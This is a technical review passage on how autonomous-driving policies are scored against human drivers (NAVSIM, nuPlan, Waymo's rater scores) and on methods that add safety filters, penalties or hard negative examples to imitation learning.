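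Human drivers averaged 91% on the unfiltered recordings. Filtering then removed every scene in which the human scored below 80%, along with scenes that were too easy because a car holding its speed and heading scored above 80%. This left about 103,000 training samples and 12,000 test samples, on which the human average is 95%.

The cutoff of 0.8 removes every scene with a collision or a departure from the drivable area, since either limits the score to 0.5. It also removes every scene in which the time to collision falls below its threshold, which limits the score to 7/12, or 0.58. It does so whether the driver made a mistake or the annotators drew a box in the wrong place. The cutoff also removes slow drivers, because even with full marks for everything else, a driver needs an EP of at least 0.52 to reach 0.8.

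Speeding and running red lights do not affect the PDMS, so examples of both can stay in the training data. The filter also discards good recoveries, as BC-Safe does in MetaDrive.

### The human waiver in NAVSIM's second version

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, present NAVSIM's second version, which scores policies with the Extended PDMS (EPDMS):

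EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 LK + 2 HC + 2 EC) / 16

DDC penalises driving against the direction of traffic, TLC penalises running a red light, and LK penalises poor lane keeping. HC measures whether the plan continues the car's recent motion smoothly, and EC measures whether successive plans are consistent with each other.

The second version also waives some penalties by giving the policy full marks on a measure if the human driver scored zero on it in the same scene. According to *DriveWLA* (2026), the waiver covers every measure except EC. If the recorded driver ran a red light and the policy does the same but otherwise drives perfectly, the policy scores 1 with the waiver and 0 without it.

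Cao and colleagues introduced the waiver because many apparent violations are labelling errors or sensible driving, such as briefly using the opposite lane to get past an obstacle. They acknowledge that the waiver could overlook real failures, because human driving "is not always a gold standard for safety".

The rule is also cruder than this rationale suggests, because it applies to the whole measure rather than to the particular event. If a misplaced box makes the human appear to hit a parked car, the policy can hit a pedestrian in the same scene without losing any points for it. The rule also requires the human's mark to be exactly zero, so a milder violation by the human, with a mark of 0.5, doesn't excuse the policy.

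The waiver applies only to the first of two stages. In the second stage, the policy plans from computer-generated views of the same place, up to two metres to the side of where the human ended up and some distance ahead of or behind it. This tests whether the policy can recover from small errors. The views nearest to where the policy's first plan ended count most, and the final score is the product of the two stage scores. Across 83 planners, this two-stage score explained about 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores, compared with 70% for a single-stage score.

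EPDMS figures from different papers are not always comparable. *WA-JEPA* (2026) uses a corrected version of the official software that recalculates the total after applying the waiver, and labels its results as corrected. Cao and colleagues discourage the common practice of reporting EPDMS on the first version's test scenes without the second stage.

### Policies that outscore the human driver

*DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, describes a system trained without imitating human trajectories. It consists of a teacher, DriveRL, and a camera-based student, DriveZero. The teacher learned by trial and error in simulation, with starting situations and destinations taken from nuPlan's recordings of human driving. It observes the true positions of nearby road users and the state of the traffic lights.

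It was the teacher that outscored human driving on nuPlan. The student, which has to work from camera images, was not part of that test. The scores are out of 100, and each scenario lasts 15 seconds:

| Test set | Human replay, recorded traffic | DriveRL, recorded traffic | Human replay, reactive traffic | DriveRL, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Val14 | 93.5 | 95.2 | 80.3 | 94.3 |
| Test14-hard | 86.0 | 90.0 | 68.8 | 89.2 |
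| Test14-random | 94.0 | 94.5 | 75.9 | 95.0 |

The large gaps in reactive traffic are weak evidence about human drivers. In that mode, a formula controls many of the other vehicles, so they depart from their recorded movements, and the replayed human car cannot respond. The comparison is fairer in recorded traffic, where the teacher leads by 0.5 to 4 points.

The nuPlan score combines at-fault collisions, staying on the road, driving direction, time to collision, speed limits, progress and comfort. DriveRL's training reward covered much the same things, whereas the human drivers were only trying to reach their destinations. A planner can also score 95 and still fail seriously in some scenarios. On Val14 with recorded traffic, DriveRL's collision score was 98.75, so it caused a collision in at least 1.25% of the 1,118 scenarios, or about 14.

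The student beat the human driver on the first version of NAVSIM, with a PDMS of 95.3 to 94.8, after training that included extra simulated scenes. These are the components:

| | Collisions (NC) | Drivable area (DAC) | Time to collision (TTC) | Comfort (C) | Progress (EP) | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 87.5 | 94.8 |
| DriveZero with extra scenes | 99.2 | 99.4 | 97.3 | 99.9 | 92.5 | 95.3 |

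DriveZero did worse than the human on all three safety measures but scored higher overall because it made more progress. Its lead in progress was worth about 2.1 points, more than it lost on safety. The 0.8 filter had already removed every scene in which the human would have lost safety points, so the human's perfect safety scores are not evidence of perfect driving.

Xiaomi's team shows examples in which the human driver hesitates or doesn't move although the road ahead looks clear. Some of these drivers were probably too cautious, but others may have been waiting for something missing from the annotations.

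Another experiment in the report suggests that human demonstrations are still good training data. With a smaller network, a student trained on human trajectories scored 93.9, slightly better than one trained on the teacher's trajectories, which scored 93.6. Unlike the recordings, the teacher can also demonstrate how to drive to a different destination, such as by turning left where the recorded driver went straight. Adding these demonstrations raised the score to 94.4.

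In *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026) create extra demonstrations by bending the human's path. They move its endpoint and shift the earlier points by an amount that grows smoothly along the path, so a path that ends one metre further left is half a metre further left at the midpoint. They simulate each altered path in the recorded traffic and keep up to 32 per scene that score at least 0.95, differ noticeably from one another and have full marks for collisions, drivable area, time to collision, comfort and direction. This produced 2.61 million paths from about 96,000 scenes.

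With additional simulated scenes, their planner reached a PDMS of 95.6. Part of the gain may come from fitting the scoring formula, because the team also used PDMS to select the training paths. However, the planner also outperformed the other methods they compared on HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator.

### How Waymo's raters score driving

Waymo asked people to judge driving instead. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 4,021 twenty-second recordings of rare situations, such as a construction zone, an animal on the road or a cyclist losing control. The recordings mix manual driving with driving by Waymo's own system.

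For one critical moment in each recording, a prediction model generated up to 64 possible paths for the next five seconds. A program narrowed these to about a dozen, and trained raters picked three of them, including at least one they considered appropriate. Each path started with 10 points. The raters took off 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. They could deduct more when several faults occurred together. Xu and colleagues treat 6 as the minimum for a safe and feasible path.

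This scale deducts as many points for one illegal manoeuvre as for an unnecessary touch of the brakes plus some hesitation. A path with one safety fault and no other faults gets 8 points, well above the minimum. The extra deductions may not prevent this, because they apply to combinations of faults.

The raters did not grade the recorded drives directly, or the policies that entrants submit. Both get a rater feedback score, which depends on how close a path comes to one of the three rated ones. At 11 metres per second or more, a path may be up to 1 metre to the side of a rated path and 4 metres ahead or behind after three seconds, and still receive its full rating. Beyond that the score falls quickly:

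score = rating × 0.1^(d − 1)

where d is the larger of the two deviations, each divided by its limit. A path 1.2 metres to the side of one rated 10 has d = 1.2 and scores 6.3. The program takes the best result among the three rated paths, repeats the calculation with wider limits at five seconds and averages the two. The lowest possible score is 4.

A plan close to a good path can still be unsafe. A plan 90 centimetres to the side of a path rated 10 can also score 10, even if that shift makes the car hit a cyclist. Because scores cannot fall below 4, a crash can also get the same score as a harmless path that the raters never considered.

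In *Poutine*, Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) report that the recorded drives in the validation set average 8.13 out of 10. They fall short partly because of faults and partly because some drives were unlike any of the rated paths. The policy that Rowe and colleagues trained to imitate recorded driving scored 8.12, so a policy needs something other than more accurate imitation to do better. They used the raters' scores as a reward for further training on fewer than 500 labelled moments, which raised the score on the hidden test set from 7.91 to 7.99.

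By October 2026 the best published result on the hidden test set was 8.135, in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026). The recorded drives scored 8.13 on a different set of scenes, so the similar scores do not establish a tie.

Xu and colleagues also compared 19 policies by rater feedback score and by average distance from the recorded path, and found only a mild correlation between the two. One of the policies that stayed closest to the recordings had one of the lowest rater scores.

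### Legal, typical or preferred

These scoring methods disagree about quite ordinary driving. The table shows what each would deduct for three examples, assuming no other faults:

| Driving | NAVSIM, first version | NAVSIM, second version | Waymo's raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling through a stop sign on an empty road | nothing | nothing | 2 of 10 points |
| Using the oncoming lane to pass a parked lorry | nothing | half or all of the score, unless the human scored zero for direction | 0 to 2 points, depending on whether they consider it illegal |
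| Waiting behind the lorry although the road is clear | up to 5/12 of the score | up to 5/16 of the score | 1 point |

Legality is the easiest standard to check with a program, but it would rule out some good driving. Xu and colleagues point out that a car may be right to drive partly off the road in an emergency, yet it would score zero on NAVSIM for doing so. Keeping only strictly legal driving would also remove a large part of any ordinary log.

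Using typical driving as the standard has a safety benefit because other road users can predict it more easily, but common habits include tailgating and rolling stops. NAVSIM's waiver is an extreme version of this standard, since one driver's behavior in a scene is enough to excuse the policy.

Raters can make exceptions that a formula would miss. But rating takes time, and someone still has to decide how many points to deduct for a traffic violation.

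Tesla also relies on people's judgement, according to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk. Isaacson writes that staff graded videos from customers' cars, and that the company trained its network on those in which the driver had handled the situation well. This standard doesn't settle whether keeping up with speeding traffic counts as good driving, but Tesla's request for European approval to exceed the limit in such traffic suggests that the company thinks it does.

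In 2022 Tesla recalled cars in the United States because its driver-assistance software could roll through stop signs. Many human drivers do the same, but the recall does not establish that the training data caused the software's behavior, and it came before the training that Isaacson describes.

Choosing between policies by nuPlan score can favor the one that runs more red lights, as an experiment in *DriveZero* shows. Running a red light does not affect the score. In a separate series of training runs, Xiaomi's team added a penalty for it to the teacher's reward. The policy then ran the light in 2.0% of the scenes where the human driver had obeyed it, down from 3.9%, but its nuPlan score fell by 1.2 to 3.1 points in all six tests.

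## Adding a safety rule to imitation of risky driving

Racing drivers are fast partly because they take bends close to the wall, so deleting the risky laps also deletes the fast ones. Another option is to keep those laps and correct the policy wherever copying them would break an explicit rule, such as staying on the track.

### The smallest change that keeps the car safe

A predictive safety filter makes this kind of correction while the car is moving. Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, describe one for racing. At each step, a driver or policy proposes an action û. The filter then searches for a sequence of future actions u₀, u₁, … that solves

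minimise ‖u₀ − û‖², subject to the predicted car staying on the track and ending in a known safe state

The filter uses a model of the vehicle to predict where a sequence of actions will lead. An end state is safe if a simple controller can keep the car on the track indefinitely from there, for example when the car is driving steadily near the centre line. If the proposed action can start a sequence that reaches a safe end state, the filter applies it unchanged. Otherwise, it applies the closest action that can.

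Suppose a car is doing 20 m/s, 50 metres from a stationary queue. It can brake at up to 8 m/s² and chooses a new action once a second. The policy proposes accelerating at 2 m/s². A second later the car would be doing 22 m/s with 29 metres left, but it would need 30 metres to stop. The filter therefore reduces the acceleration to 1.6 m/s², the highest value that still leaves room to stop, and from then on the car has to brake as hard as it can. A careful driver would have slowed down much earlier. The filter prevents the collision but doesn't otherwise improve the driving, which is why *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (2025) describes filters as limited by the quality of the policy underneath.

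Tearle and colleagues tested their filter on a 1:28-scale car, on a track 80 centimetres wide. The filter predicted the car's motion 60 steps, or 0.75 seconds, ahead and kept it on the track even when a person with a joystick deliberately swerved towards the wall. They also kept the filter on while training a policy with DAgger, in which an expert labels the states that the policy reaches. The filter intervened repeatedly in the first round of driving but made almost no major corrections a few rounds later.

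This filter needs the car's position and speed, which Tearle and colleagues got from a motion-capture system. A policy that has only a camera image can't use the filter directly.

### The filter as a second teacher

*A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing* (Cao, Joa and Borrelli, 2025) instead uses the filter during training, when a simulator can supply the exact state. The expert is a program that receives this state, while the learner may receive only a camera image and the car's velocities. The aim is for the learner to output the action the filter would produce when given a plain clone's action.

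To make this trainable, they shorten the filter's horizon to one step. A state counts as safe if some sequence of actions can still complete the task without breaking a limit, so the filter only has to check the next state. They also replace the strict rule with a penalty. The joint loss for each recorded moment is

‖π(y) − π_E(x)‖² − λ log p(f(x, π(y)))

Here y is what the learner observes, x is the true state, π is the learner's policy, and π_E is the expert's policy. The function f predicts the next state, p is a classifier's estimate of the probability that this predicted state is safe, and λ is the penalty's weight.

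Suppose λ = 1 and the policy misses the expert's steering command by 0.2. The cloning term is 0.04 in either direction. If an error away from the wall leads to a state with p = 0.99, the penalty adds 0.01, for a total of 0.05. If an error of the same size towards the wall leads to a state with p = 0.6, the penalty adds 0.51, for a total of 0.55. The penalty can also pull the policy away from the expert when the expert's own action leads to a dangerous state.

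The cloning term in the derivation originally uses the plain clone's action, which Cao and colleagues replace with the expert's. To justify this, they assume that the training data matches the situations the policy will meet and that the clone is unbiased on the training set, meaning that its errors average zero. The errors need to average zero for each observation, not just overall. A clone that steers too far left in half the bends and too far right in the others could have zero average error, but copying it would not be the same as copying the expert. If the errors don't average zero for each observation, the loss still makes sense as cloning with a penalty, but it no longer approximates a filtered clone.

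Two further networks learn f and p from recorded laps. Every state in a successful lap is safe, because the rest of the lap shows a way to finish from there. Failed laps are harder to label, since a car that hits the wall at the sixth bend may have been safe at the second. The method therefore drops any state from a failed lap that lies among nearby states from successful laps, and labels the rest unsafe. For example, if successful laps passed a certain point 40 and 60 centimetres from the wall, the method would drop a state from a failed lap at 50 centimetres with similar speed and direction, but label one at 10 centimetres unsafe.

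This labelling works because the car is alone on the track and the simulated physics is deterministic. In traffic, it would also label drives as safe when they avoided a crash only by luck.

### Fifty laps in a row

Cao and colleagues ran three experiments in a racing simulator based on CARLA, each comparing the joint loss with plain cloning in the same DAgger framework. The expert drove less as training went on, but its actions remained available as labels throughout. The method is therefore not offline learning, and a log of human driving could not simply replace the expert. After training, the policy network drives alone, without the filter, the classifier or the vehicle model.

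Both methods produced a policy that completed 50 consecutive laps following the centre line at 1 m/s using the camera, but the joint loss needed less training. The same was true of racing when the policy received the full state. Lap times were similar on average but varied less with the joint loss than with plain cloning or the expert.

In racing with the camera, the joint loss produced a policy that completed 50 laps within 80 epochs of training, whereas plain cloning never completed more than ten laps. The successful policy averaged 5.665 seconds a lap, 18% slower than the expert's 4.805, and kept a safe distance from the walls.

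Fifty laps are weaker evidence than fifty separate tests because every test began from the same position and followed the same track. Cao and colleagues also stopped training when a policy completed 50 laps for the second time. This stopping rule matters because performance repeatedly peaked at around 100 epochs and varied a great deal during training.

### Why a weighted penalty can fall short

Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, tested each policy from 120 starting positions and repeated the training several times. Their racing expert, which had full information about the car's state, was itself unsafe, leaving the track or turning more than 90 degrees off course in 26% of episodes.

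They compared a weighted penalty with a method that keeps imitation and safety apart. After each ordinary cloning step, it takes up to eight safety steps, which pull the network's actions towards those a safety filter would choose. All the learned policies below drove without a filter:

| Driver | Episodes with a violation | Lap time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 25.8% | 5.171 |
| Expert with a filter | 0% | 5.219 |
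| Plain clone | 15.3% | 5.144 |
| Clone of the filtered expert | 6.7% | 5.189 |
| Weighted penalty, λ = 0.1 | 5.8% | 5.136 |
| Weighted penalty, λ = 10 | 20.7% | 5.209 |
| Alternating steps, λ = 10 | 1.0% | 5.139 |

Even with corrected demonstrations, the clone broke a limit in one episode out of fifteen, although the filtered expert it copied never did. Close to a limit, a small copying error can take the car over it, and the cloning loss penalizes errors toward the limit no more than errors away from it.

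A weighted penalty can also leave the steering unsafe, however large its weight. Suppose the expert steers 10 degrees and the safe limit is 6. If the penalty is λ times the squared excess over 6, the total loss is lowest at (10 + 6λ) / (1 + λ) degrees. That is 8 degrees for λ = 1 and 6.4 for λ = 10, and no finite weight brings it down to 6. Raising λ brings the angle closer to the limit, but a large penalty also makes training less stable. At λ = 10, the number of violations ranged from 8 to 73 out of 120 across training runs.

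This penalty measures distance from the filter's action, while the 2025 loss uses a learned classifier, so the comparison doesn't directly test the 2025 method. But both add a weighted safety term to the cloning loss, so both have to compromise between imitation and safety.

The alternating method seems to work largely by changing which states enter the training data. Cao and Borrelli trained a plain clone from scratch on data collected during one of its runs. The clone broke a limit in 3.6% of episodes, compared with 31% for a clone trained on data from a plain-cloning run. A fixed driving log doesn't change in response to the policy, so much of this benefit might disappear in offline learning.

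### Penalties on recorded highway driving

Acerbo, Alirezaei and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Imitation Learning on Real-Life Highway Data for Human-like Autonomous Driving*, used a fixed log of one person driving a Toyota Prius along 29.2 kilometres of highway-like road. The team removed lane changes, cut-ins, merges and stretches with no car in front, leaving only ordinary car-following. The penalties therefore mainly had to correct the clone's mistakes rather than reckless driving in the demonstrations.

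The policy outputs three points that, together with the car's current position, define a smooth curve called a B-spline. The curve always stays inside the polygon around these points, so the team could constrain the whole path by constraining the points. On a bend, though, the polygon can cross the lane edge even if all its corners are inside the lane.

For each point, the training loss adds a penalty for the left lane edge, the right lane edge and the car in front:

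penalty = 1000 × ln(1 + eᶻ)

where z is how far the point lies beyond the limit, or a negative number if it lies within it. If z is in metres, a point one metre beyond the limit adds 1,313, a point exactly on it adds 693, and a point five metres inside adds 6.7. The network learns to avoid high penalties, but nothing forces it to stay within the limits.

Acerbo and colleagues tested the policies in a detailed simulation of the car and its sensors. On a recreated stretch of the recorded drive, the plain clone drifted out of its lane after a few seconds as its small errors compounded. The policy trained with penalties stayed in its lane and drove much like the human, though more smoothly.

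They then tested both policies on a one-kilometre curve behind a car travelling at a constant speed between 25 and 32 m/s. A run failed if the policy's car left its lane or came within one second of a collision. The policy with penalties completed paths that the plain clone could not, but it still broke a constraint in three scenarios. Acerbo and colleagues point out that the leading car was close to its minimum speed in all three, so the time to collision was shorter from the start.

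The penalty itself may also have contributed, because it discourages overlapping with the leading car much more than it discourages tailgating. A plan that brings the car to five metres behind the leading car adds only 6.7 to the loss, but if the gap is closing at 5 m/s, the car is already at the one-second limit.

Acerbo, Swevers and colleagues later built a controller with explicit constraints into the policy (*MPC-based Imitation Learning for Safe and Human-like Autonomous Driving*, 2022). This lets the policy enforce those constraints while the car drives instead of relying on what the network learned from penalties.

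### A safety layer in training or only at test time

*Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (Geiger and Straehle, 2022) ends its policy with a safety layer that replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. The layer divides the possible forward and sideways accelerations into a grid of boxes. For one action in each box, it checks whether the car could still escape by emergency braking or swerving, whatever the other vehicles did within assumed limits on their speed and acceleration.

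A bound on how fast the safety margin can change extends this check to the whole box. If the margin is 2 metres at the centre and shrinks by at most 4 metres for each m/s² of change, every action within 0.5 m/s² of the centre is safe. The layer leaves actions in safe boxes unchanged and moves the others to the nearest safe box. If no box is safe, the car performs the escape manoeuvre found at the previous step.

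The policy learns by GAIL, with the layer in place throughout. Training without the layer and adding it afterwards would be simpler, but Geiger and Straehle prove that this can make the imitation much worse. Let ε be the distance between the trained policy's distribution of states and actions and the driver's, T the number of steps, and c the largest cost of one step. If the layer is there during training,

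difference in total cost from the driver ≤ 2εTc

If the safety rule is added only at test time, the bound is 4εT²c / ν, where ν is the share of time the driver spends in the least visited state. They also construct a case in which the difference does grow with T² until it nears its maximum of about Tc.

In this case, the driver follows another car at a constant distance. The policy occasionally speeds up and gets too close, but it has learned to drop back. A safety layer added at test time blocks the close approach, and the only safe action left is to move onto the side strip. The policy has never been there and hasn't learned to return, so it stays there.

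If the policy speeds up with probability 0.001 at each step, then with the safety layer it spends an expected 4.9 steps away from the driver's position in a 100-step drive and 18.8 in a 200-step drive. Without the layer, it spends only about 0.3 and 0.6 steps away, but some of those steps are unsafe. A policy trained with the layer can learn to return from the side strip or avoid it.

The proof assumes that the driver is always safe. Geiger and Straehle say that training with the layer would have an even larger advantage if the driver were unsafe. With such a driver, though, ε could not fall to zero, however much data there is. For example, if the layer forbids 10% of the driver's recorded actions, ε is at least 0.1.

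They tested the method on highD, a set of car trajectories recorded by drones above highways. They used about 1,500 trajectories from one straight section and tried two types of policy, so the results below are given as ranges. The error is the average distance from the human driver's position over four seconds.

| Method | Error | Crashed or left the road |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.44–0.47 | 11–13% |
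| GAIL with a penalty for collisions and other unwanted actions | 0.48–0.53 | 11–22% |
| Layer added at test time | 0.59–0.60 | 0% |
| Layer in training and at test time | 0.57–0.60 | 0% |

The layer eliminated crashes whether or not it was included in training, and including it reduced the error by at most 0.02. Four seconds may be too short for the predicted advantage to appear. The test was also fairly easy because the other cars repeated their recorded movements, vehicles behind the policy's car disappeared from the simulation, and the team had removed starting positions that were already unsafe.

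More recent work on reinforcement learning also favours training with the safety mechanism. According to *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), using the same filter in training and deployment is critical because the policy then learns strategies that avoid unnecessary interventions.

### Wrong grip, missing limits and unpredictable drivers

A filter is only as reliable as its vehicle model. In the example with the stationary queue, suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 5 m/s². The filter still allows the acceleration of 1.6 m/s², and the car hits the queue at 48 km/h. If the filter had used the correct braking figure, the car could have stopped in time.

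*Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by giving a safety filter the wrong value for tyre grip. In simulation, a deliberately poor controller left the track in every run without the filter. With the correct grip value, the filter prevented every violation, and it tolerated errors of about 0.10 in the friction coefficient. When the true coefficient was 0.92, an error of 0.20 led to violations in 40% of runs if the assumed grip was too low and 43% if it was too high. With an error of 0.30, the violation rate was about 90% in both directions.

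Underestimating grip can therefore also be unsafe, because the filter's corrections can themselves take the car off the track. On a slippery surface, however, overestimating grip is worse. With a true friction coefficient of 0.72, the car left the track in 73% of runs when the filter was set to 0.92 and in 17% when it was set to 0.52.

Sahin and colleagues also tested the filter on a full-size electric car, with a professional driver trying to leave the track. The car stayed within the limits in every session, but the assumed grip was never more than 0.12 from the true value of 0.92. They did not try the larger errors that had caused failures in simulation.

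A safety filter that runs in the car can use a new grip estimate when it starts to rain. If the filter was used only to train the policy, its assumptions are built into the policy's weights, and changing them requires retraining.

These methods also enforce only the limits that someone has written down. Sahin and colleagues' filter keeps the car's centre of gravity on the track but does not check its corners. A filter with no rule about red lights will not stop a policy from running them.

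Other drivers are harder to model than tyres. Acerbo and colleagues' penalty assumes that the car in front keeps a constant speed. If that car brakes at 6 m/s² from 30 m/s, after three seconds it will be 27 metres behind its predicted position. Their artificial tests could not reveal this problem, because the leading car never braked.

Geiger and Straehle make the opposite assumption, planning for the worst that others could do, and acknowledge that this can make the policy too cautious. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s and the one behind needs half a second to react. If the rear car can brake at 6 m/s² and the front car at 8 m/s², the rear car needs a gap of 34 metres. If they are assumed to brake at 4 and 10 m/s² instead, it needs 83 metres, far more than drivers leave in heavy traffic. The layer is also slow. Each calculation of the safe actions took about 1.5 seconds on an ordinary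 processor, during which a car at 30 m/s covers 45 metres.

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) reports a similar conflict in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for safe driving that Intel's Mobileye used in its test fleet. When operating conditions are uncertain, it is hard to guarantee safety without making the formulas too restrictive. A change in the surroundings can also create danger even when every driver is following the rules, for example if cars keeping the right distance for a dry road suddenly reach ice.

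## Training on crashes and near misses as negative examples

A safety rule protects the car only from hazards that someone has written down. Researchers have also tried collecting examples of driving that goes wrong, including the crashes and near misses that a filter would throw out, and training the policy to avoid them.

Suppose a human driver passes a van parked on the right, leaving a gap of 60 centimetres. One planned path runs 80 centimetres to the left of the human's for its whole length, and another runs 80 centimetres to the right. Both have an average distance error of 0.8 metres and a squared error of 0.64, so the cloning loss is the same for both. But the left-hand path clears the van by 1.4 metres, while the right-hand path hits it. A path one metre to the left is also safe, but its squared error is 1.0, so its loss is higher than that of the path that hits the van.

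More recordings of careful drivers would not remove this problem, which *Beyond Imitation* (Wang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) calls an objective mismatch. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that imitation fails to distinguish safe paths from unsafe ones that look human.

The right-hand path is a hard negative, an unsafe example that closely resembles a safe one. A path that leaves the road at a right angle would be much easier to find, but training on it would help little, because a policy that already drives reasonably well would never take such a path.

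### Generating failures near the human's path

Wang and colleagues' method, BeyondDrive, trains a network to produce hard negatives. The network uses flow matching, which turns random noise into a realistic path in small steps. Generators of this kind tend to produce the same few outputs repeatedly, so the team adjusts the sampling to favour variety. A filter then keeps the unsafe paths that are close to the human driver's. The training loss pulls the planner's path towards the human's and away from the negatives.

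BeyondDrive scored 89.7 on the first version of NAVSIM with Latent TransFuser, a camera-based planner that outputs a single path. *SafeAlign-VLA* (Tian, Lian and colleagues, 2026) lists 84.0 for TransFuser, a closely related planner that also uses lidar. The gap is large, but some or all of it may come from changes in training other than the negative examples.

### Searching a fixed set of paths for failures

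*Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a more controlled comparison. Its method, NegWAM, takes a world-action model, a network that predicts both upcoming camera images and the car's own path, and continues training it with hard negatives.

Zhang and colleagues could not use the model's own output as a source of failures, because eight paths drawn for the same scene differed by only two centimetres on average. Instead, they search a fixed collection of about 16,000 four-second paths. For each training scene, they take the paths whose average distance from the human's is less than one metre, simulate each one in the recorded traffic, and store those that score zero on EPDMS, the metric in NAVSIM's second version. Each training step draws up to 16 of the stored paths at random, leaving out any within 0.3 metres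 of the human's. About 86% of the training samples have at least one usable negative, and the median negative is 0.80 metres from the human's path.

The first of two new losses pushes the policy's path away from each negative:

loss = max(0, 0.9a − d)

where a is the distance between the negative and the human's path, and d is the distance between the negative and the policy's path. In the example with the van, a is 0.8, so the loss applies only when d is below 0.72. A plan 20 centimetres to the right of the human's has d = 0.6 and a loss of 0.12. A plan 20 centimetres to the left has d = 1.0 and no loss. The loss is also zero for a plan that matches the human's exactly, so it never conflicts with perfect imitation.

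The second loss trains the network to judge whether a path suits the scene, since the right-hand path would be harmless if the van were not there. The network gives the human's path a score s and each negative a score sₖ, and the loss is

−log [ exp(s / 0.1) / (exp(s / 0.1) + Σ exp(sₖ / 0.1)) ]

With a single negative, the loss is 0.69 if both paths score the same and 0.13 if the human's path scores 0.3 and the negative path scores 0.1. Scoring and planning use the same layers, so training one also changes the other. Zhang and colleagues remove the scoring part before the model drives, so planning takes almost exactly as long as before.

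They tested the method on navhard, NAVSIM's difficult two-stage test, and also rebuilt BeyondDrive on the same network with its original negatives:

| Further training | EPDMS on navhard |
|---|---|
| None | 37.7 |
| Imitation only | 38.2 |
| BeyondDrive | 38.8 |
| Scoring loss only | 38.8 |
| Repulsion loss only | 39.1 |
| Both losses (NegWAM) | 40.4 |

More imitation accounts for 0.5 points of the improvement, and the negatives account for the other 2.2. BeyondDrive's negatives added only 0.6 points beyond the gain from more imitation. Part of NegWAM's lead over BeyondDrive may come from tuning, because NAVSIM has no separate validation set and Zhang and colleagues compared settings on navhard itself. The six other settings they report scored between 39.0 and 39.8, still better than BeyondDrive but by a smaller margin.

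On navtest, the ordinary test set, the EPDMS rose from 92.2 to 93.3. BeyondDrive scored 92.9 and the human drivers 97.9.

### Better road keeping but no fewer collisions

The components of the score change the picture. Each cell gives the result for DriveWAM, the same kind of model without negatives, and then for NegWAM:

| Test | Collisions (NC) | Drivable area (DAC) | Time to collision (TTC) |
|---|---|---|---|
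| navhard, first stage | 96.8 → 96.6 | 88.7 → 94.4 | 95.6 → 96.0 |
| navhard, second stage | 79.5 → 79.2 | 75.8 → 78.0 | 75.7 → 75.3 |
| navtest | 98.4 → 98.1 | 96.7 → 98.4 | 97.7 → 97.5 |

NegWAM left the road less often, but its collision score was slightly lower in all three rows. These differences of 0.2 or 0.3 points may be noise, but there is no sign that training on unsafe paths taught the model to avoid other road users.

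The way the negatives were chosen may explain this. Moving a path sideways by less than a metre often puts a wheel over the edge of the road, whereas many collisions depend on timing. If most of the negatives were road departures, the model was trained much more on avoiding those than on avoiding collisions.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that every violation gets the same label. A path that crosses the road edge by a few centimetres counts the same as a head-on crash, so training cannot prioritise avoiding the crash.

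The labels also depend on the evaluator's assumptions. A path that misses a cyclist by ten centimetres isn't a negative, because a poor time to collision lowers the EPDMS without making it zero. A path that hits a traffic cone isn't a negative either, because the collision only halves the score. The recorded traffic cannot react, so the simulation may count a crash that another driver would have braked to avoid.

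The model cannot learn from failures outside the fixed collection of paths. If no path in the collection swerves around a ladder in the road, the model is never trained to reject a bad swerve. Zhang and colleagues add that the average distance between paths is a poor guide to danger, because two paths of almost the same shape can have different outcomes if the car's speed or timing differs.

The paper also shows two cases in which NegWAM crashed and the original model did not. In one, the human overtook a stopped car on the left. The original model slowed down behind the car, but NegWAM drove straight into it.

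### Learning from the policy's own mistakes

BeyondDrive and NegWAM place failures around the human's path, but always start from a situation that the human driver reached, so they don't address what happens after the policy has drifted into other situations. *Validity Learning on Failures* (Arasteh, Elmahgiubi and colleagues, 2024) finds those situations by letting the policy drive.

Their planner generates candidate paths and gives each a probability. It first learns by imitation to prefer the candidate closest to the expert's path. The expert is a rule-based program with access to the exact state of the CARLA simulator. The planner then drives through 12-second clips in which the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. If it crashes, leaves the road, breaks a traffic rule, brakes or steers too harshly, or gets stuck, every state from that clip goes into a failure dataset.

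Nobody has recorded what the expert would have done in these states. But the other vehicles' movements are known, so a program can check which of the candidate paths are valid, meaning safe, legal, comfortable and not stuck. The loss is

−log ( total probability of all valid paths )

The loss is 1.61 when the valid candidate paths have a combined probability of 0.2, and it falls to 0.11 when they have 0.9. It does not depend on how the policy divides the probability among those paths, so this method does not need the expert that DAgger relies on. Each training step also includes ordinary imitation of the expert to keep the policy from forgetting what it learned earlier.

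Arasteh and colleagues tested the policies on Bench2Drive's 220 scenarios, where other vehicles react, and on separate recordings where they do not. All the policies below received exact information about their surroundings:

| Training | Bench2Drive driving score | Bench2Drive success rate | Clips with a collision, recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 60.0 | 49% | 29% |
| Validity loss on expert data | 60.0 | 49% | 28% |
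| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 74.6 | 60% | 22% |
| Validity loss on failures | 77.3 | 72% | 16% |
| Expert program | 82.4 | 84% | – |

In the second row, the same loss had almost no effect when the training states came from the expert's drives, so the improvement depends on practising in situations where the policy had failed. The imitation loss jumped when training on failures began and never returned to its earlier level. The policy was driving more safely but resembling the expert less, so it would be rated worse if success were measured by distance from the expert.

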